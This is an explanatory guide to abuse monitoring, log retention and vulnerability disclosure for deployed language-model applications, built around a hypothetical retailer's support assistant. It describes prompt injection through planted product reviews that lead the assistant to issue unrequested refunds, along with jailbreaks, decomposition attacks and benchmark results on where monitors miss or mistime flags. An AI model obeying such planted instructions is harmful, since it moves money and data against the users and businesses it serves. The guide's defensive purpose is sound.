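# Monitoring deployed AI applications for abuse and handling outside vulnerability reports

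## What abuse monitoring and vulnerability disclosure are for

Abuse monitoring means watching a product in live use for signs that someone is using it to do harm. Vulnerability disclosure is the process through which people outside a company report weaknesses in its products and agree with the company on when to make them public. Both are older than AI. Shops and banks have long watched for fraud, and Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, credit software security with about 30 years of established disclosure practice. Companies that build products on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, need both because testing before release misses many problems. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a survey of AI reporting systems that also proposes a new one, argue that developers cannot find all the critical flaws themselves,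 especially when people use a system in settings its makers never considered.

### One request, several parties

Suppose an online retailer runs a support assistant on its website. Customers type questions, and the assistant looks up orders, reads product pages and issues refunds. It handles 100,000 sessions a day. A session is one continuous run of exchanges between a user and the application, including any tool calls. The retailer built the assistant on a model that another company trained and offers through a programming interface. That company is the model provider. The retailer is an application developer, meaning a company that builds a product on a model, often one supplied by someone else.

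A customer tells a retailer that her kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The retailer's server sends the model provider her message, the conversation so far, the retailer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) and a list of tools the model may call. The model cannot access the order database directly. As OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes, the model returns a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with certain inputs. The application runs the code itself and sends the output back with everything that came before, and the model then writes its reply or calls another tool. Her request takes two such rounds, one to find the order and one to refund it.

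Money therefore moves only when the retailer's own code runs. That code can refuse a refund larger than the price paid, even if the model's output calls for one. Because the retailer's code issues the refund, the retailer and the provider also see different parts of what happened.

| | Retailer (application developer) | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the session | All of it | Whatever the retailer sends |
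| Customer's account, address and past orders | Yes | Only what the retailer puts in the request |
| What followed: a paid refund, a complaint weeks later | Yes | Only the tool output that goes back to the model |
| Similar attempts against other companies' applications | No | Yes, where its contracts let it look |
| The model's training and internal workings | Only what the provider shares | Yes |

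The provider and the companies that deploy its AI can each detect abuse that the other would miss. When a thief reports the same missing parcel from six accounts, the provider sees what look like six unrelated customers, but the retailer can match the delivery addresses. If someone tries one trick on forty companies' chatbots in an evening, each company has a single odd session in its logs, and only the provider can notice the pattern across all forty.

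### Abuse, vulnerabilities and the words around them

Abuse and vulnerabilities are separate problems, though they often occur together. Abuse can happen without a vulnerability. For example, a man orders headphones, receives them and tells the retailer's assistant that they never came. The assistant checks the order, applies the retailer's policy and refunds him, as the retailer designed it to. The next week he does it again from another account. The model may not need repair, since the same lie works on human clerks.

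A vulnerability can exist without abuse. For example, a researcher asks the assistant how to clean her kettle, and it opens the product page, which includes customer reviews. She finds that an instruction planted in a review can lead the assistant to refund her order, although she never asked for a refund. She tests this once, on her own purchase, and takes the review down. Nobody has lost anything yet, but a seller could hurt a competitor by planting the same instruction in reviews of the competitor's products.

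The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a malicious actor could exploit to cause harm. The older definition from software security, which Cattell and colleagues quote, is narrower because it requires the weakness to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Many language model failures fit neither definition. If the assistant tells customers that they have 60 days to return a kettle when the policy gives them 30, no attacker is involved and no system has been breached.

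Researchers therefore use the broader term "flaw". Cattell and colleagues define it as unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. This definition relies on the developer's own documentation, so it is hard to apply where the documentation is thin. They propose widening the scope as common unforeseen uses appear. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as any condition or behaviour that allows someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Because implicit policies count, a company cannot define a flaw away by leaving the rule unwritten. Their definition applies whether or not there is malicious intent or any harm so far. They call the event an incident once harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred in the real world. The weakness in the review text is both a flaw and a vulnerability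 from the day the retailer launches the assistant, and it produces an incident when a rival seller uses it.

A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful use, such as training that makes a model refuse certain requests, a classifier that screens messages, or a cap on refunds. Two common attacks on language models are jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user prompts the model in a way that gets it to do what its safeguards should prevent. In prompt injection, an attacker who may never open a session with the model hides instructions in material it reads, such as an email, a web page or a product review, and the model follows them.

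Organisations define "prompt injection" differently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, applies the term to any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, and calls the attack "indirect" when it is hidden in material the application reads. One organisation's figure for prompt injection may therefore include attacks that another would leave out. The difference between a jailbreak and an indirect injection also affects how to respond. Suspending the account that typed a jailbreak at least targets the right person, but the customer in a session affected by an indirect injection may only have asked an innocent question.

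### How software companies handle reports

Ordinary software has a fairly settled process for handling reported bugs. Someone who finds a bug in a web browser, for example, sends the maker a private technical description. The maker confirms the problem, writes a fix and ships it to users, and the details then become public. This process is called coordinated disclosure, and the finder and those affected agree on when to publish. The period of secrecy, called the embargo, gives the maker time to act before attackers learn of the bug. Reporting privately also protects the finder, because it is evidence of good faith if lawyers get involved. Publication gives users and other defenders information they can act on, and a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, gives known bugs standard identifiers.

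Vendors were often slow to fix vulnerabilities when they could choose the publication date. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' software, recounts that its researchers had earlier spent more than a decade working that way. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team therefore set a deadline of 90 days, after which it would publish with or without a patch. By July 2025 it had recorded 2,131 vulnerabilities under that deadline and had published 95 of them with no patch available, which it counts as 95.5% fixed in time. It also reports that one vendor's response became 40% faster, based on bugs in the same target over seven years. Neither figure comes with a control group, so vendors might have sped up without the deadline.

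A 90-day disclosure deadline became common, though never universal, and deadlines are now getting shorter. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), Project Zero has dropped the extra 30 days it used to allow for a finished patch to spread, and will cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets targets of 30 days for critical and high-severity bugs and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. It covers bugs Anthropic finds in other people's software, and generally leaves reports about Anthropic's own products to a different policy. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), which also concerns other people's software, leaves the timeline open-ended by default. People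 disagree about how short a deadline should be, chiefly because AI now helps attackers find the same bugs sooner.

A company that wants such reports can set up a vulnerability disclosure programme, which has a published channel and published rules but no payment, or a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports. Paying for reports requires more detailed rules. For example, one bounty policy on HackerOne, a platform that hosts reporting programmes, rewards only the first report of a given vulnerability, and only if the company can fully reproduce it. Several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause earn a single bounty.

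Those terms fit a browser bug better than a chatbot flaw. A prompt that works on one attempt may fail on the next, so reproducibility becomes a matter of frequency. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend that reports about a model's outputs state how often the relevant prompts produce the undesirable output. An unpaid programme is probably the sensible start for the retailer, because a company that cannot keep up with free reports will not cope better with paid ones. The programme needs an address, a page of rules and somebody who reads the mail.

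### When there is no final fix

The whole process assumes that a fix exists and that the problem ends once users have it. Under Project Zero's older rules, if a vendor declined to issue a patch, the team published the details and then treated the matter as an ordinary bug. Even in conventional software, it could be hard to tell whether a bug was fixed. Help Net Security reports that the team and a vendor sometimes needed several exchanges to agree on a bug's status, and that under the new policy the timing of publication no longer depends on that status.

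The assumption often fails for language models. Their behaviour is probabilistic, so, as Cattell and colleagues point out, a model has no distinct exploited and non-exploited states, and the remedy may be to retrain it or redefine its purpose. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that success rates for prompt-injection attacks had declined over time, which is progress, but the vulnerability remains. A company can usually offer only a partial fix, which makes a flaw harder to exploit or less harmful without removing it.

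The retailer and the model's provider can make different changes. The retailer can stop passing reviews to the model, or have its code require a click from the customer before any refund goes through. Neither step alters the model's tendency to follow instructions it finds in a text. Only the provider can train against that tendency, and other shops' assistants built on the same model may share it. Other providers' models may share it too, as Longpre and Appel note that a flaw in one general-purpose system is often present in others. Longpre and colleagues found that companies do not, by default, pass on the reports they receive, so a report that reaches only the retailer may protect only the retailer's customers.

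The provider needs more detail than a report like "the shop's chatbot gave me a refund" contains. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and the channel the reporter used to reach it, but most reporting systems in the survey asked only for the model's name or left the rest to free text.

### How each job helps the other

When a fix is partial, somebody has to keep monitoring the system after the fix ships. Bengio and colleagues define post-deployment monitoring to include tracking a system's performance, gathering user feedback and making repeated improvements in response to problems found in real use. Monitoring and disclosure inform each other, as the retailer's case shows.

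Say the retailer receives the researcher's report about product reviews, and an engineer writes a query for sessions in which the assistant read a product page and then issued a refund the customer had not requested. Running the query over the past month's logs helps the retailer find out whether anyone used the weakness before the report came in, and so whether it already has an incident to deal with. The engineer can also run the query on new sessions as a detection rule. The rule can catch attempts made before the engineers change the code, and later attempts that get past the change. It will stay useful longer if it looks for the behaviour, an unrequested refund, rather than the exact words in the researcher's test.

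Now suppose that no researcher had reported the weakness. An analyst reviewing the refund figures notices 40 sessions from one day, or one in 2,500, in which a customer asked a simple product question and a refund followed. The sums are small and the customers' messages look harmless, so nobody would have investigated any single case. When the analyst compares the 40 sessions, they all involve products from the same seller, and each product page carries a recent review from the same new account. The retailer has found an unreported vulnerability through the abuse it made possible, and now has a weakness to report to the model provider, as the outside researcher would have had.

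The analyst could make that connection only because the logs included the review text and the tool calls. If the retailer had kept only the customers' messages and the assistant's replies, the 40 sessions would have looked like product questions with some unexplained refunds.

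## Deciding what to record and how long to keep it

A company must decide what to log before it knows what abuse it will face. Keeping everything indefinitely is a poor solution because the logs also contain customers' addresses and complaints, and sometimes the health problem that led a customer to return a product.

### What goes into a record

The table shows a record the retailer might keep for the customer whose kettle arrived broken.

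| Field | Entry for the kettle refund | What an analyst can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Session and request IDs | Session 7F21, three requests to the provider | Which stored text a provider's warning refers to |
| Account and end-user identifier | Account 58213, known to the provider as u_a83e | Whether the same person has done this before |
| API key | The website assistant's key | Which product sent the request, and whether someone has stolen a key |
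| Time | 4 December 2026, 14:02:10 to 14:03:41 | The order of events, and sudden bursts |
| Model and system prompt versions | Model snapshot of 12 November, prompt version 31 | Whether odd behaviour began with an update |
| Messages and replies | Full text, without card numbers | What the customer asked for |
| Retrieved documents | Returns policy, version 12, with its hash | What else the model read |
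| Tool calls with arguments | Find order 90417; refund $39 on it | What the model requested |
| Tool results | Order found, $39 paid; refund issued | What the retailer's code did |
| Safeguard scores | Injection 0.02, fraud 0.11 | Which sessions to read first |
| Refusals and blocks | None | Whether someone kept trying after a refusal |
| User approval | Click on "confirm refund" at 14:03:22 | Whether the customer wanted the money to move |

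The retailer's own code has to write some of these entries. A customer's click is evidence that they confirmed a refund, but the model's statement that they did is only more model output. Requests and results also need separate entries. If a planted instruction led the model to call for a $390 refund on a $39 kettle and the code refused, a log of completed refunds would not show the attempt.

It is easy to forget to log retrieved documents because no customer typed them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a position paper that matches types of attack to the records needed to spot them. It recommends logging each document's identifier, source, age and text, along with a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text that changes with any edit. One of its examples, similar to the retailer's problem, is a product-review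 page with hidden text that instructs an agent to pay the page's creator a tip. With hashes alone, an analyst could see that the same review appeared in 40 sessions, but if the seller had since deleted the review, nobody could read its instructions to the model.

Zhang and colleagues also want the log to include the raw prompt, because invisible characters in it can be a sign of an attack. An application that cleans up text before logging it removes those characters.

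### Giving the provider a stable identifier for each user

The retailer sends all 100,000 daily sessions to the model provider under one API key, the secret string that identifies its account. Unless the retailer adds an identifier to each request, the provider cannot tell the retailer's customers apart. If a visitor discovers that the support assistant will discuss topics other than kettles and spends a week asking it about dangerous pathogens, those questions will appear to the provider to come from the retailer.

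One person's abuse can get an application blocked for all its customers. OpenAI sorts requests by risk, and responds with errors and a warning email when an organisation repeatedly reaches the high-risk levels. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. If the application sends an identifier for each end user, OpenAI can block only the person responsible. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, warns that requests without a user identifier share one identity for the whole account, so a block triggered by one person can affect everyone.

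The identifier should be stable, so that a user's repeated attempts carry the same label, and pseudonymous, so that the provider does not learn who the customer is. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends a hash of the username or email address, and a session ID for visitors who have not logged in. A visitor identified only by session will look like a new person on every visit. Anthropic likewise asks for hashed identifiers in *API Safeguards Tools*, and suggests that developers store an ID with every call so that they can find the exact text behind a complaint. Neither company requires user identifiers.

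A plain hash of an email address gives weak protection, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. The retailer would do better to hash its internal account number together with a secret key, or to assign each account a random string and keep the lookup table private. Either label also stays the same if the customer changes their email address.

Anthropic is testing a fuller version called user profiles, in which a developer can register details such as a customer's country and account status, then attach the profile to each request. This gives Anthropic more information about the customer but somewhat reduces the customer's privacy.

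Identifiers do little to stop someone who can open a new account in a minute. OpenAI tells developers to prevent blocked users from returning through new accounts. It also warns that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block could be awkward to undo.

### How long providers keep the text

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if needed to comply with the law or protect against harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses, and data derived from them, such as classifier scores. With OpenAI's approval, customers can choose Modified Abuse Monitoring, which leaves their content out of the logs, or Zero Data Retention, which also switches off some other storage. They then become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

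Anthropic requires 30-day retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. The group began with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. For its other models, Anthropic describes the default in two ways. *API and data retention* states that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, while *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* calls 30-day retention "standard" and mentions organisations that already have it. A developer should check its own contract.

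Many developers reach a model through a cloud company instead, which can change who holds the text. The table shows how this works for Claude, according to Anthropic. The "data processor" is the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf.

| Route to Claude | Data processor | Retained text from Covered Models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Anthropic holds it for 30 days, unless a special arrangement applies |
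| Microsoft Foundry, on Azure | Anthropic | 30 days, with retention set for each Azure subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | 30 days, inside Amazon's cloud |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | 30 days, inside Google's cloud |
| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Same policy as Anthropic's own API |

For Bedrock and the Google-managed service, Anthropic refers customers to the cloud company's documentation for equivalent privacy controls. The table covers only Claude, so a retailer using another company's model on any of these clouds needs the terms for that model and service.

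AI providers can still keep some data from customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic may keep these customers' flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material. It may also withdraw zero retention from particular customers on particular models, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse. It may then store flagged content and have people read it, under an option it calls Safety Retention.

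At both companies, a zero-retention contract does not cover features that need stored data to work, such as file storage and batch processing. Anthropic warns developers not to rely on its API to block these features under zero retention, so an engineer could turn one on and leave customers' text with the provider without noticing.

### The 30-day rule for Claude Fable 5

Until 9 June 2026, zero-retention contracts could cover Anthropic's best models. Anthropic ended this when it released Fable 5. Forrester told readers in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that the new rule overrode agreements they had already negotiated, with no way to opt out. Older Claude models stayed on their existing terms, and consumer plans already had a retention period.

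Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company retains data because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. Espionage and data extortion campaigns may also look like a series of ordinary tasks until someone views them together. Anthropic later added the example of stolen customer credentials, which are hard to detect without a record of normal traffic.

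The argument for storing requests is sound, because a system that discards each request after checking it cannot compare it with later ones. But Anthropic does not say in either of its explanations how much misuse the stored text has revealed, or why it chose 30 days over 10 or 90, so outsiders cannot judge whether 30 days is the right length.

Many regulated companies had difficulty with the rule. Anthropic acknowledged this in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, and announced an alternative in which customers can store the logs themselves. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported the change as a retreat under pressure from business customers. But in early December Anthropic still required 30-day retention for Covered Models unless a customer had the new arrangement or express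 permission.

### What customers lose either way

A customer who tells a shop's AI assistant why she is returning a medical device has reason to want that text deleted. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) list logs as a source of private information leaks, and insiders with access to logs as attackers a company should plan for. Governments can also ask for the text. Anthropic notes that law enforcement requests may cover content as well as account records. Encryption and staff rules reduce these risks, but once a company has deleted a conversation, it can no longer leak it or hand it over.

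Deletion also protects abusers. Suppose the man who falsely reports missing headphones now does it once every six weeks. If the retailer deletes everything after 30 days, its log never contains more than one of his claims, and each claim looks like an ordinary lost parcel. Deletion can hurt honest customers too. If a customer notices after two months that a stranger has redirected her refund, the retailer can no longer reconstruct what happened.

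The conflict is easier to resolve if the retailer sets a separate retention period for each field. It can catch the headphone thief using the account, order, amount and date, without his conversations. A year of these records would show at least eight claims. The planted review is harder to handle because the analyst needed the text itself to find the cause.

### Keeping less than everything

One compromise is to keep safeguard scores and delete the conversation text. The retailer could still see that an account's injection score was high in nine of ten sessions. But the scores reflect only what its classifiers were built to detect at the time. When a researcher reports a new kind of attack, the retailer can't search old conversations for it or run a better classifier over them.

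Another option is to store text only for flagged sessions. The retailer would hold 3 million conversations at any time if it kept every session for 30 days, and 30,000 if it kept only the 1% that its monitors rated most suspicious. This works for abuse that the monitors recognise, but a monitor that checked only customers' messages and refund amounts would probably have missed all 40 of the planted-review sessions. Adding a random sample helps a little, though a 1% sample would still have had about a two-in-three chance of missing all 40. One of OpenAI's encrypted-storage options allows for a random sample alongside flagged content.

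A company that does keep the text can limit who reads it. Anthropic states that its staff cannot read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log they cannot alter. The retailer can apply the same principle at little expense by requiring a case number before anyone opens a session and having someone outside the review team check the access log. Providers can also have a model summarise large numbers of conversations, as Anthropic does with Clio, so that analysts see patterns without reading individual chats.

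The newest arrangements separate storage from analysis. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, differs in that OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full alert (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer may share the text if it wants to appeal.

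Both designs address the main objection to 30-day retention, that the provider holds the text, but they also give the customer more work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a company that adopts Anthropic's scheme must staff the alert queue itself. A large bank already has people for that, but a retailer may not. Neither company explains in its announcement whether its system can match activity across different customers' stored data, which it would need to do to catch someone trying the same trick on forty companies' chatbots.

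The retailer could reasonably start by keeping full text for 30 days, and flagged or disputed sessions until it closes the case. It could keep account identifiers, tool calls, refund amounts and scores for a year. It should tell customers about these periods before they start typing, and check that its provider's terms do not contradict them.

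## Detecting abuse within a single session

Once the retailer keeps logs, it needs a way to check them for abuse. The options range from a few lines of code to a second language model that follows the whole conversation.

| Detector | Input | Output | Relative cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and rate limits | Message text, tool inputs, counts per minute | Match or no match | Almost nothing | Anything outside the listed patterns |
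| Single-message classifier | One message, sometimes with its reply | A probability of harm | One run of a small model per message | Harm that only several messages together reveal |
| Session monitor | The whole session so far | A suspicion score after each message | The highest, and it grows faster than the session | Abuse spread over several sessions or accounts |
| Layered design | Everything for a cheap check, a small share for a costly one | The costly check's score for that share | Often a small fraction of running the costly check on everything | Whatever the cheap check lets through |

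### Rules and rate limits

A rule compares something in the session with a fixed pattern or number. The retailer could flag any refund above $500, or any session with more than three refund requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the inputs to tool calls with their usual range. If a payment function normally handles sums under $1,000, the system would block a call for a much larger sum. A rate limit caps how many messages an account can send in a given time, which slows down someone trying hundreds of variations, whatever the messages contain.

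Rules about actions, such as the earlier query for unrequested refunds, tend to stay effective longer than rules about wording, because people can phrase a request in endless ways but every refund has to go through the refund function.

Rules about wording can also score a whole conversation instead of matching one phrase. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, does this with a formula that doesn't call a language model. Each message gets points for the categories of suspicious wording it matches, such as 0.3 for claiming that someone in authority has approved the request. The session's score is the highest message score, plus 0.45 times the share of messages that match anything, plus 0.15 for each category after the first. Repetition and steady escalation add bonuses, and the system blocks the request at 0.7. Four messages in a row that each score 0.5 in the same category give 0.5 + 0.45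 = 0.95. Corll adds instead of averaging because an average would stay at 0.5 however long the user persisted.

The formula flagged 90.8% of 588 attacks (its recall) and 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations (its false positive rate). The false positive rate is informative because nearly all the harmless conversations were real ChatGPT sessions. The recall is less informative, since Corll built almost all the attacks from sentences already sorted into the formula's own categories. The formula caught nothing in two other collections, in which people escalated gradually or relied on social engineering. A patient fraudster talking to a shop's assistant would probably sound more like the people in those collections.

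### Classifiers that read one message

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to estimate a probability, such as the probability that a message is attempted fraud. It can recognise an abusive request even when no rule lists its wording. Its main weakness is missing context, since a message like "yes, do that" can be harmless or harmful depending on what came before.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced a pair of classifiers, one that read users' prompts and another that read the model's replies. Each read only half of the exchange, and testers found ways to make each half look harmless. The replacement, an exchange classifier, reads the reply alongside the prompt while the model is still writing. Testers found 2 serious jailbreaks in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older pair.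 The new classifier roughly halved the rate but used 50% more computing, and two jailbreaks are too few to estimate the rate with much confidence.

A probe is a classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. The model computes them anyway, so a probe adds almost no compute, much less than other kinds of classifier. Only the company running the model has access to the activations, so the retailer has to use a small separate classifier or rely on the provider's probe.

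### Signals that build up over a session

Some signs of abuse appear only when messages are compared. Zhang and colleagues propose watching for near-duplicates of refused requests, which can mean that someone is rewording a request until it works. Software can measure how similar two messages are by converting each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for messages with similar meanings.

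They also propose watching for sudden shifts of intent and for a steady fall in safety scores across successive messages. To detect a shift, a classifier labels the purpose of each message, and the monitor looks for a jump from, say, order tracking to other people's account data. They did not test any of these signals.

All of these signals have innocent explanations. Customers repeat themselves when an assistant misunderstands, and many people contact support about two things at once. The signals are therefore more useful as combined evidence than as individual triggers.

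One way to add them up is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a statistical method from the 1950s for noticing that a process has changed. *SafeDream* (2026) applies it to jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. A classifier gives message *t* a risk *r* between 0 and 1, and the running total *G* follows the rule

*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + ln(*r*ₜ / (1 − *r*ₜ)) − *κ*)

The logarithm turns the risk into log-odds, a scale on which separate pieces of evidence can be added. The constant *κ* is the average log-odds of messages in harmless conversations, so a typical harmless message adds about zero to the total and a riskier one increases it. The system raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

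Suppose that, in one session with the retailer's assistant, *κ* is −2.94, which corresponds to a risk of 5%, and the alarm level is 5. The risks in this example are invented, and they take the earlier messages into account.

| Customer's message | Risk | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks when his coffee grinder will arrive | 0.03 | −0.53 | 0 |
| 2. Hears that the carrier delivered it, says it never came and asks for a refund | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0 |
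| 3. Asks again in other words, after the assistant refuses and offers an investigation | 0.20 | +1.56 | 1.56 |
| 4. Asks a third time and says a manager approved it | 0.25 | +1.85 | 3.40 |
| 5. Asks how long an investigation takes | 0.04 | −0.23 | 3.17 |
| 6. Asks for the delivery address on another customer's order | 0.30 | +2.10 | 5.27 (alarm) |

Messages 3 and 4 nearly repeat a refused request, and the intent shifts in message 6. No message scores above 0.30, so a classifier that alerts at 0.5 would flag none of them. The harmless question in message 5 barely lowers the total. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long harmless opening doesn't offset the scores of later messages.

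An alarm level that is too low can flag honest customers. A customer whose grinder really is missing, and whose refund a manager really did approve, could easily send the first four messages. He would set off the alarm at a level of 3 but not at 5.

*SafeDream* cites a proof that CUSUM gives the shortest detection delay for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes independent observations from known distributions. Messages in a conversation depend on one another, and nobody knows how the next attacker's messages will be distributed. CUSUM is still a sensible choice here, but the proof does not show that it is optimal.

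### Monitors that read the whole session

A running total of classifier scores can miss a decomposition attack, in which someone splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, because each request may add very little to the total. Recognising the task requires a monitor that can assess what the requests achieve together. This is usually a second language model that receives the session so far, with instructions on what to judge, and returns a score.

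Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built such a monitor in *Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors*. After each prompt, it estimates the probability that the user's prompts so far serve a harmful goal, and it halts the session when the estimate crosses a threshold. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) report in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that Chen, Joshi and colleagues compared ten models in the monitor's role. A small model whose instructions included worked examples or a request to reason step by step did better than reasoning models that cost far more.

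Even a small model becomes expensive if it rereads the whole session after each message. In a session of ten equally long messages, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 message-lengths, compared with 10 for a classifier that reads each message once. At 40 messages, the figures are 820 and 40. Rereading would be affordable for the retailer's short support chats, but not for an agent that works through hundreds of steps.

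### Checking when the first flag comes

Chen and colleagues gave a monitor full credit for flagging the first request, before the user had done anything wrong. Pramod and colleagues argue that scoring should account for flags that come too early as well as too late. An early flag interrupts legitimate work, and one raised after the agent has sent the stolen data or paid the refund can't prevent the abuse.

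They define a harm window for each harmful transcript. It opens at the first message in which the agent commits to any harmful action and closes at the tool call that carries out the overall goal. In one of their transcripts, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails stolen financial data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68 and excludes the draft because an unsent email harms nobody.

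Their interval metric gives a monitor one point if its first flag falls inside the window and zero otherwise. A monitor that flags message 14 and then message 25 scores zero if only message 25 is in the window. A monitor's interval credit is its average score over all harmful transcripts. The median window for prompt injection is two messages, because the agent announces what it will do and then does it. The median for decomposition attacks is ten.

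The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts:

- 1,165 decomposition transcripts, of which 582 are harmful
- 582 more harmful ones with unrelated requests mixed in
- 1,644 copies of harmful transcripts, cut short where the agent refuses
- 2,828 prompt-injection transcripts, in which the agent obeys the planted instruction 1,881 times and ignores it 947 times

Much of the transcript data is simulated. The requests in the decomposition transcripts come from Chen and colleagues' dataset, and the injection transcripts begin with recorded runs from AgentDojo, an existing test. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, generated nearly everything else, including the results of tools that were never run.

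Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen used language models with different instructions, and three used guard models, which are trained specifically to classify text as safe or unsafe. The table gives results for four of the 17, with Gemma 4 also acting as the monitor.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on the alarm level or on where in the transcript the flag falls. The recall and interval figures are measured at an alarm level that lets the monitor flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts.

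| Monitor | Decomposition: AUC | Recall | Interval credit | Injection: AUC | Recall | Interval credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the agent's latest message, judges its action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Reads the session, judges its content | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 | No usable level | No usable level |
| Reads the session, judges the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
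| Picks out suspicious quotes, then judges those | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

Monitors that read the session and judge the agent's actions score about 0.95 on decomposition and 0.99 on injection. The monitor that judges the session's content does slightly better on decomposition but scores 0.52 on injection, hardly better than chance. Every injection transcript contains a planted instruction, including the harmless ones, where the agent ignores it. The content monitor reacts to the instruction whether or not the agent follows it, so it gave 63% of the harmless transcripts the maximum score.

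Whether that is a failure depends on what the alarm is for. The retailer needs a monitor that judges actions if it wants to stop a refund that nobody requested. But it would also want to know about a planted review that the assistant ignored, even though the benchmark counts an alert about that as a false positive.

All the monitors were poor at locating decomposition attacks. The best interval credit was about 50%, and even that is inflated because Pramod and colleagues chose each alarm level using the same transcripts they scored. When they set the level in advance on separate harmless transcripts, interval credit fell to 38% for the quote-based monitor and from 43% to 21% for the session monitor that judges actions.

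Nearly all the lost credit came from flags raised before the window opened. The researchers examined 21 of these early flags and found that 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting the phishing message. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the window had been marked as opening too late, and only one had no basis. A security analyst might welcome most of these warnings, but poor timing is a bigger problem for a system that blocks sessions automatically. The window's opening point is uncertain, since a language model chose it and a model from another company picked the same message in only 27 of 40 transcripts.

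Refusals caused more trouble. When the agent declined at the first harmful step, monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts on most of the models tested. The content monitor usually scored the refusal itself between 8 and 9.3 out of 10. A retailer using this monitor would get many alerts about requests its assistant had already refused.

The 10% limit on false positives is also very loose, since for the retailer it could mean nearly 10,000 harmless sessions flagged each day. Pramod and colleagues chose it because most of their monitors could meet it. With a 2% limit, the table's first three monitors had a usable alarm level for only one of the six monitor-threat pairs. Since the transcripts are fixed, good results on them don't show how a monitor would fare against someone actively trying to avoid it.

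The benchmark partly supports Chen and colleagues' case for monitors that are cheap to run. For decomposition, reading the whole session gave a higher AUC than reading one message on all nine models tested both ways, and even very small models performed adequately. For injection, however, the AUC of the monitor that judges actions fell from 0.98 to 0.81 when it used a 2-billion-parameter model instead of a 27-billion-parameter one from the same family.

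Gemma performed badly as a monitor when given Chen and colleagues' instructions with worked examples, assigning the maximum score to between 10% and 31% of harmless decomposition transcripts. Asking Qwen3.6 to reason step by step made it produce 38 to 113 times as much output and slightly lowered its AUC. Step-by-step reasoning helped Gemma a little, with a similar increase in output. For the retailer, changing what the monitor judges looks like a better first step than paying for longer reasoning.

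### When a score justifies an alarm

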